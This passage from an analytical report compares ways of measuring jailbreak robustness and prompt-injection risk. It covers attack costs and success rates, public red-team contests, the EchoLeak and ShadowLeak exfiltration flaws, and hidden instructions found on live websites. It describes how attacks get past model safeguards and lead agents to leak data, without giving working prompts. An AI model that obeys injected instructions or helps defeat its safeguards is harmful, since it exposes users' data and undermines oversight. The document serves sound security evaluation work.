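Xu and colleagues also tested Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. Across 13 attacks on two models, it cut the success rate by more than half in 22 of 26 cases. Nasr and colleagues, also using HarmBench, got past it 100% of the time. The base models and judges may have differed, but the most likely explanation is that most of the 13 attacks adjust to the model's answers without taking account of how the defence works. The best defence in Xu and colleagues' study, which reads the model's internal signals, stopped every attempt by most of the attacks. That result is provisional until someone has designed an attack specifically against this defence, and Xu and colleagues call for such tests.

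### An old jailbreak for a new DeepSeek model

Fixed tests can also predict failure very well. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, for FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism.

They then tried a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two further attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, so these attacks avoided the problem described in StrongREJECT, that a jailbroken model may comply but give useless answers.

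Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and that it failed to block any of them.

Another fixed test of V4-Pro gave a far more reassuring result. The cloud company Ubicloud scored it at 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, using two attacks from JailbreakBench, both invented in 2023. This was the lowest of the four scores Ubicloud listed, and the other three were between 99.5 and 100, but a buyer could easily have taken 93.5 for a good mark.

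Both tests were static but used different old attacks. A person with no expertise and fifteen minutes to spare would probably try the social-media jailbreak first, so FAR.AI's test was close to a threat-specific evaluation for that attacker. Passing a static test shows only that a model resists the attacks in the set, but failing one reveals a real weakness, which in this case DeepSeek can't fix in copies people have already downloaded.

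### A score for the gap

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that sets standard tests for AI. Buyers can use the benchmark to compare many models by a single number. It first measures how often a model gives acceptable answers to a set of hazardous prompts. It then rewrites the prompts with known techniques, such as role-play, misdirection and a change of language, and measures again. The same automated judge marks every answer as violating or non-violating under MLCommons' definitions. The difference between the two scores is called the "Resilience Gap".

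Across 39 text models, the average score fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the models received a lower safety grade. Five models that also accept images lost 25.27 points on average. MLCommons presents this drop as a standard measure of how well systems resist jailbreaks, and says companies can use it in risk assessments and audits.

Using the same prompts and judge for both scores avoids several of the faults that Chouldechova and colleagues describe. The judge could still make more mistakes on answers to rewritten prompts than on answers to ordinary ones, which would distort the gap between the scores. The gap is also a poor guide to which model is safer. A model that falls from 95 to 80 has a larger gap than one that falls from 60 to 55, but the second model gives many more harmful answers both before and after the attack.

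Any fixed set of attacks also distinguishes models less well as developers learn to block those attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench*, a database entry on the benchmark of that name, already marks it as saturated. MLCommons planned to add more attacks in version 1.0, which would help for a while. But a buyer still couldn't learn from a longer list how much work a new attack would take, so FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the estimated cost of breaking them.

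## Pricing a jailbreak, and two verdicts on GPT-5.6 Sol

The cost of a jailbreak depends first on how many tries it takes. In general, $k$ independent tries that each work with probability $p$ succeed at least once with probability

$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI testing company, lists how often a single attempt succeeds against each of 54 models. In November 2026, 1.4% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra worked. At that rate, an attacker has a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 tries ($1-0.986^{100}$) and an even chance in about 50. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7%, which gives an attacker an even chance in about 12 tries.

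### When tries are not independent

An average of 1.4% could mean that every request has a 1.4% chance of getting through, or that 1.4% of requests always get through and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a request 100 times. For a given average, the more requests differ in difficulty, the more the formula overstates how much repetition helps.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) measured an attack that keeps sending randomly altered copies of a request to a small Llama model. The attack succeeded on 43.5% of 200 requests within five calls. If all calls were independent and equally likely to work, it would have succeeded on more than 99.9% within 100 calls. It actually succeeded on 96.0%, so about eight requests were much harder than the rest.

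Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% succeeded. At that rate, a person who sent the average number of messages, more than 1,200, would almost certainly succeed at least once, yet only 1,179 people did. Many of the others probably gave up after a few messages, but skill probably explains part of the difference.

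The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who learns from each refusal does better on later tries. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks of this kind.

### Computation as a price

Some jailbreak attempts take far more computation than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. It counts about $2NL$ operations each time a model with $N$ parameters processes $L$ tokens (words or parts of words), and twice as many for computing a gradient. It gives totals in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

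Let $R(\lambda)$ be the share of requests on which an attack succeeds within $\lambda$ steps, and $C(\lambda)$ the average computation spent per request by then. Plotting $R$ against $C$ as $\lambda$ grows gives a *risk-compute curve*. Two numbers summarise it:

$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda):R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\}\qquad\qquad \text{AE}=\frac{1}{C(\lambda_{\max})}\int R\;dC$$

$C_{50}$, the *compute to 50% risk*, is infinite if the attack never succeeds on half the requests. AE, the *average efficiency*, is higher for attacks that succeed early. As defined, AE is an average success rate, but the published values are in success per TFLOP, which implies a further division by computation. AE can still compare attacks when $C_{50}$ is infinite. Against one version of Tulu 3, two attacks failed to reach 50%, but one had seven times the AE of the other.

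Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three families of attack. The gradient attack needs white-box access and searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. In the refinement attack, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. The template attack puts the request into ready-made disguises. These are the results for three small open-weight models, with the success rate within ten steps in brackets:

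| Model | Gradient attack, $C_{50}$ in TFLOPs | Refinement attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Breaking Qwen2.5-7B half the time took about 400 TFLOPs with the gradient attack and 23 with templates. A tester who had tried only the gradient attack would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of about 17. The extra safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break by refinement but easier to break with the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, which the gradient attack's strings don't resemble. The gradient attack needs the model's weights, so whether the training was an improvement depends on whether attackers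 can get them.

An attacker who can't do this may prepare the strings on another model. Strings made for a much smaller Qwen model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. The success rate quickly levelled off as computation increased.

The absolute compute figures may be too low because they seem to leave out some of the judging. By the paper's own formula, the 8-billion-parameter judge uses about 32 TFLOPs to read a typical input once, which is more than the paper reports for the whole template attack. Including all the judging would narrow the gap between the attacks. None of the attacks took long in practice. A gradient run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. That would deter few attackers, so for models of this size the main obstacles are probably skill and access.

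### Equal budgets

He and colleagues argue that computation is the wrong unit for measuring attacks on commercial models. Outsiders don't know how much computation a closed model uses, and each suspicious call brings the attacker closer to a rate limit or a ban. They instead count calls to the target model and, separately, calls to the attacker's helper model.

The number of calls allowed can change which attack ranks higher. Within five calls to the small Llama model, an attack that uses a language model to plan its rewrites succeeded on 60.5% of requests, compared with 43.5% for the random alterations. Within 100 calls, the random alterations led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Fixed templates differ because an attacker with eight of them has nothing new to send after the eighth call.

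The most successful attack in the study averaged about four calls to the target, but it made many calls to the helper model to prepare them. That attack would suit someone with a powerful computer and only one account to lose, while someone with many stolen accounts and no helper model would do better with random alterations.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, did a similar exercise for attacks that lead up to a harmful request over several messages. They ran five such attacks with their original budgets of up to 50 exchanges, then limited them all to ten. They also checked how many successes remained when three different judges had to agree. Against OpenAI's older GPT-5, the success rates were:

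| Attack | Original budget and judge | Ten exchanges | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second because the other attacks' scores in the first column had depended more on long searches and lenient judges. A developer who used that column to choose which attack to defend against first would have picked Chain of Attack, even though X-Teaming was more than twice as effective under equal conditions.

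### FAR.AI's price list

In July 2026, FAR.AI converted such budgets into dollars for four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

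The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each combination was first tried on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tried on 24 more, and if it again succeeded on at least half, it was tried on all 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

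| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

The headline prices, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are averages: what the random search cost, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to find the first:

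$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\cdot\big[\,8+\bar s\,(103-8)\,\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot D$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, and a share $\bar s$ of combinations does well enough to reach a full test of 103 requests, including the first eight. $|V|$ is the number of combinations, and $w_v$ is the chance that combination $v$ passes both checks. The factor $D$ raises the estimate when successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one trick expose less of a weakness than ten separate tricks. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, one combination in ten passes the first check, one in fifty passes both, and $D$ is 1. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination and tries 50 combinations, at a total cost of about $88.

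By this formula, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. The two calculations rank the models in the same order but differ on which domains are cheapest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, while under the formula cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The announcement also says Grok's $58 jailbreak works in every domain, although neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

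For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the formula would divide by zero. FAR.AI instead reports a lower bound of $14,200, based on a standard rule for events that haven't been observed. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 in the whole pool would work, so an attacker choosing at random should expect to try more than 330 before finding one that does. The bound partly reflects how much FAR.AI tested, since testing twice as many combinations without a success would have doubled it. The bound is also the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is safer.

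The automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes that people recognised. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Missed successes are less likely to explain OpenAI's zero, because people read 100 randomly chosen answers from GPT-5.5, the previous model, and found no successful jailbreaks.

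The random search predicted the expert's results well, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini. Some of that agreement was expected because the expert used the same building blocks. For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, the search did not indicate what a different kind of attacker might do.

### The institute's verdict

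The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, attacked GPT-5.6 before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, "often developed within hours". Some worked throughout long agentic tasks in which the model found software flaws and developed ways to exploit them. The jailbroken model also seemed to keep its skill on public hacking benchmarks.

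This is a more demanding standard than FAR.AI's. OpenAI expects serious help with a cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of turns. If the turns were independent and the attacker couldn't retry, a jailbreak that works on 75% of single requests would get through 20 turns in a row only 0.3% of the time ($0.75^{20}$). FAR.AI sent its requests as ordinary chat messages, with at most a scripted follow-up, so it didn't test for the kind of failure OpenAI considered most dangerous.

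The same disagreement had arisen over GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model either, but the institute had developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Claude Fable 5 had a perfect result as well, a month after the US government restricted it over a jailbreak.

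### Why the verdicts differ

FAR.AI and the institute tested slightly different systems. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported before launch, and FAR.AI tested the released model the following week. This probably explains little of the difference between their verdicts, because the institute expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. Stanislav Fort, the founder of a security company, told Fortune that such fixes block particular attacks but leave the general weakness in place (Kahn (2026), in *Jailbreaks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, U.K. agency finds*).

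The institute had much better access. Its testers could read the monitoring model's reasoning, the wording of OpenAI's policy, and the filters' labels for each message as it arrived. An ordinary attacker sees only that an answer has stopped and has to guess which safeguard stopped it. Kahn notes that this access probably shortened the work, though nobody has published how long the same team would have taken without it.

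The attack method probably mattered at least as much. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them against every model and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. A group led by Xander Davies, who heads the institute's red team, developed one of the excluded methods. OpenAI doesn't describe how the institute found its jailbreaks, but testers who receive live feedback from the filters have a strong reason to use it.

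The institute's testers were also highly skilled, but skill alone doesn't seem to be enough. FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks at about 12 times the random rate on Grok and 26 times on Gemini, but found none on the other two models. The expert chose all 500 combinations without adjusting them to any particular model, so the experiment measures the value of experience in choosing fixed attacks. It is weak evidence of what the same person could do with a day to work on GPT-5.6 Sol alone.

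Computing power is no substitute either. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at an assumed dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's bound. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak from this search, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and OpenAI's fixes reduced that to zero. The institute's human testers still kept finding working jailbreaks.

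### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long its team takes to break them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second took more than seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse.

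In other comparisons from the talk, jailbreak times varied widely with the attacker's goal and the model. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

FAR.AI also found biology the hardest domain to jailbreak. Its random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini in every other domain, but none in biology for any of the four models. The agreement between two such different tests suggests that developers have protected biology best. A company's overall reputation for safety is therefore a poor guide to how its model will respond to a particular kind of request.

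Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The team broke the 10-minute model with a public attack it already knew, so the 40-fold increase is the difference between trying an old attack and developing a new one. The testers also get better with practice. If they work twice as fast as they did a year ago, a model that takes them the same time to break has safeguards that are about twice as strong. They can also do more in an hour than most criminals, few of whom have spent two years breaking the same companies' safeguards.

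Hours can still be roughly converted to dollars. If a specialist charges $200 an hour and needs ten hours, the jailbreak costs $2,000, about a seventh of the $14,200 minimum that FAR.AI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues state that their figure applies to someone using their toolkit, so the two figures don't conflict. But a buyer who took $14,200 as the least any attacker would have to spend would be badly misled.

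### What a deployer can conclude

FAR.AI's test is close to a threat-specific evaluation of an attacker with a few hundred dollars, public techniques and little patience. A company choosing a model for a public chatbot will face many such attackers, so FAR.AI's leaderboard is a better guide for it than the institute's results. FAR.AI tested four rival products under nearly identical conditions and found a large difference between them. The institute's results for GPT-5.6 include no comparison with Grok or Gemini, so a buyer who read only those results might wrongly conclude that all models are equally easy to break.

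The institute's test is closer to a worst-case evaluation, though it has a definite goal. It matters most to someone deciding whether to release a model that could do serious damage if a capable group got past its safeguards. That person should plan for the safeguards to fail and ask what would limit the harm afterwards. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring accounts and on reserving the most sensitive abilities for verified users. It may restrict or ban accounts after repeated suspicious requests. Neither FAR.AI's prices nor the institute's hours include the money or time an attacker would lose when that happens.

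Neither test covers an experienced attacker with an ordinary account. Gray Swan's November contest comes closer, since members of the public attacked the models. They had some success against all 24 models on its leaderboard, though only 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. But one success in a contest isn't a universal jailbreak. A more direct test would give the institute's team ordinary accounts on the live product and record the hours they needed and the accounts they lost.

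## Hidden instructions to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, browse the web or run code. FAR.AI's prices and the UK institute's hours apply to attackers who prompt a model directly. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls only a web page, an email or a file that the agent reads, and the victim is usually the user. The attacker doesn't need an account with the AI company, so the company has no account to ban. But attackers usually can't see the agent's answer, so they may never learn why an attempt failed.

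### An assistant that reads the mail

A realistic threat model has to specify what the assistant reads, what it can do and what the attacker gains. Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that summarises their email, opens files in shared storage and sends messages. Anyone who knows a worker's email address can send text that the assistant will read. If the assistant follows an instruction hidden in an email, it could find a contract and send it to the attacker, who might sell it to a competitor.

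This theft depends on what the assistant can read, open and send. An outsider can't reach an assistant that reads only colleagues' messages. An assistant that can't open files gives the attacker less to steal, and one that can't send anything has no obvious way to pass data on. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 System Card* (2026) calls injections especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act for the user. Other attacks need fewer of these abilities. An attacker who only wants a warning left out of the morning summary doesn't need the assistant to open a file or send a message.

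An attacker targeting one worker has to send another email for each new try, which somebody might notice. An attacker who doesn't care whom they rob can instead send one email each to many people. If an injection works 0.2% of the time, 10,000 recipients yield about 20 successes. The success rate for a single try therefore matters most for mass mailings, while the rate after many tries matters most for an attack on one chosen person.

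### Tasks and injected goals in AgentDojo

The best-known fixed benchmark for such attacks is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals across the four settings. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. In one of them, the user asks how many appointments they have that day, and the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code.

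The testers put the injected text where an outsider could plausibly write it and where the agent will read it during the task. Afterwards, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent followed the injected instructions, for instance by sending an email. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. A second program checks whether the agent still completed the user's task.

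In 2024, attacks on the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector cut this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often tried the attacker's task and failed. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that a model was incompetent.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating their attacks as a fixed test, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any one attack. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues confirmed this warning. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes third-party instructions that the agent ought to follow, so an agent can't do well by ignoring all third-party instructions.

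Fixed tests now reveal little about the best models. Anthropic reports that its own have saturated most public benchmarks for prompt injection.

### Two public contests

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan invited the public to attack 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces for about $170,000 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every scenario. By Gray Swan's count, attacks succeeded in 1.47% of chats with the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

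Participants could either type to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it read. The direct attacks had an average success rate of 5.7% and the hidden ones 27.1%. Both averages exceed 3.4%, so they must have been calculated differently from that figure, but the gap between them is large. A company that tested only what its own users might type would have missed the more effective kind of attack.

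Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models. The researchers turned 4,700 successful attacks into a benchmark called ART and ran it on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. One query was enough to get a model to break its rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten queries were enough in nearly all of them for most models.

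The successor contest, in late 2025, covered only hidden instructions, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent also concealed what it had done in its final answer to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still succeeded against Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

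Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 attacks in the researchers' collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, with success rates from 44% to 81%, while none of those collected from the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* found that many of the 1,433 winning attacks in another contest also didn't depend on the application. Testing a shopping agent may therefore reveal something about an email agent's vulnerabilities.

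Dziemian and colleagues call their threat model more permissive than real life. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while the sender of a malicious email would have to guess both. But the contest limited attackers to one injection per conversation, so it didn't cover someone who gains an agent's trust over several messages.

### Where the rankings agree

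Only a few models have both AgentDojo and contest results. Nasr and colleagues' fixed AgentDojo attack succeeded in 30% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in none against GPT-5 Mini. In the successor contest, Gemini was again the weakest, and the larger GPT-5 models were among the strongest. SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained to ignore injected instructions, is an exception to this agreement. Its designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but Dziemian and colleagues place it among the open-weight models, which they found generally less robust.

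A fixed test made from recent contest attacks does better. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Opus 4.5 remained the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the least resistant in the live contest, had an attack success rate of 45%, lower than Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51% and Qwen3 VL at 53%. Some of the agreement with the live contest is automatic, because the attacks came from that contest and each model also faced those that had already succeeded against it.

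The rates vary much more across tests than the ranking does. Opus 4.5 has rates besides the 0.5% and the 2.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for a single try on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, and 63% after 100 tries. In Anthropic's browser tests, the rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A buyer who sees only one of these numbers can't tell whether it describes typical attempts, selected attacks or a protected product.

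### What developers publish

Anthropic has dropped ART because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. It now reports results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan contest, chosen because they worked on many models. A single try succeeds 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 tries, the rates rise to 2.0% and 20.0%. If tries were independent, 15 would succeed against Sol about 38% of the time, so its failures are probably concentrated in certain scenarios.

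The same system card gives results for four Claude models in different kinds of work. These are the success rates with extended reasoning switched on and without added safeguards:

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 tries | Coding, per try | Operating a computer, per try | Browser, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
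| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Each column uses different scenarios and attacks, so results can be compared only within a column. Sonnet 5 ranks last on the benchmark but first in the browser. Someone who chose a browsing agent by the benchmark would prefer Mythos 5, even though hidden instructions succeed against it in the browser about 32 times as often as against Sonnet 5. Results for a single model can differ as much between settings. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards.

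The products' safeguards change the order again. In Anthropic's browser product, "auto mode" combines a check on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in 129 scenarios, with ten tries each. By the rule FAR.AI used for its lower bound, zero failures in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a weakness in about 2% of similar ones. The attackers' scenarios may also differ from the testers'. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets.

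Anthropic's product can also switch models partway through. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the product can pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The system card for Fable 5.1 includes this switch in its injection tests, which seems sensible because Opus 4.8 had the highest attack success rate in the browser column. Developers are also beginning to invite attacks on finished products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty, sponsored by several laboratories, for injections against agents in production software.

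### EchoLeak

In 2025 Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), that allowed a theft very similar to the one in the email example. Copilot could read a worker's mail and their employer's documents. With one email, an outsider could make it collect internal data and put them into a web request that the outsider could see. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes this as the first real attack of its kind on a working product that needed no click from the user. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no customer who had been attacked.

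Researchers had seen most of this before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a malicious email made the assistant fetch data from the inbox and hide it in a link, although the worker still had to click the link. ShadowLeak followed EchoLeak and affected OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence that criminals had used it.

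AgentDojo and the spring 2025 contest both included the right kind of attack goal, extracting private information. But in AgentDojo's simulated office, stolen data leave through the agent's email tool, and a program that checks for a sent email would not have detected the web request in EchoLeak. The contest's tools were also simulated, so neither test could show how data could leave Microsoft's product. Aim Security found out by attacking the product itself, much as McAfee did with the Tesla.

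### Injections on live websites

Hidden instructions are already on the public web, though few resemble EchoLeak. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further scans of internet servers raised the total to 15,387. Sorted by apparent aim, with some injections counted more than once, they were:

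| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 |
| Stop it reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job applicant | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

About 81% of the injections in the crawl came from the sites' own operators, many of whom apparently wanted to keep AI companies from collecting their pages. A threat model that assumes the attacker is a thief doesn't fit these operators. AgentDojo's second, less quoted score is the share of user tasks that an agent still completes under attack, which better captures the effect most of these injections would have. In 2024, most models scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack than they did without one.

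Most of the injections don't work. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

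The count of 13 attempted thefts is a minimum, because the search relied on known English phrases and couldn't detect sites that show their injections only to AI visitors. It also didn't cover private email, the channel used in EchoLeak. Criminal interest seems to be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August. None of these reports establishes how often agents paid.

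### Limiting what the agent may do

A company can also restrict what the agent can do, whatever its model's score. Suppose the email assistant can send messages only to addresses that the worker has typed or approved. If a hidden instruction leads the model to try to send the contract to a stranger, the mail software blocks the message. The block doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the instruction, so it also works against attacks that nobody has tried. An attack success rate of 0.2% doesn't give that assurance, because it describes only the attacks in the test.

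Amazon's assistant Q for Business could leak data through links, so Amazon stopped it from displaying them, according to *Trust No AI*. Dziemian and colleagues, who organised a contest to measure agents' resistance to hidden instructions, likewise recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from deciding its next action. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, which is a reason not to rely on the model alone.

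Such limits make an agent less useful. One of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to take the account number from that file, so a rule against doing so would block genuine payments as well as fraudulent ones. Agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted also have trouble with tasks whose next step depends on what a message says. A classifier such as the one in auto mode is more flexible, but it has to judge which actions are dangerous, so an attacker may be able to fool it.

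A limit on an agent also has to cover every way data can leave the system. A rule about outgoing email would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the data left in a web request. Testers still have to attack the finished product to find any routes the limit misses, but this is a narrower job than testing every possible wording of an instruction.

An agent must be allowed to take some actions that an attacker can use to cause harm. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, instructions hidden in a marketing email get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An assistant that sorts mail needs permission to do both. The company could reduce the damage by showing the worker a list of every skipped message. Beyond that, it depends on the model to resist hidden instructions, so it has to measure how well the model does so.

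## Red teams that imitate known attackers, and the intrusions that followed

Banks have paid outsiders to attack their live systems for much longer than AI companies have. UK financial regulators have overseen these tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. It is an unusually thorough threat-specific evaluation, in which testers imitate groups that could plausibly target the bank.

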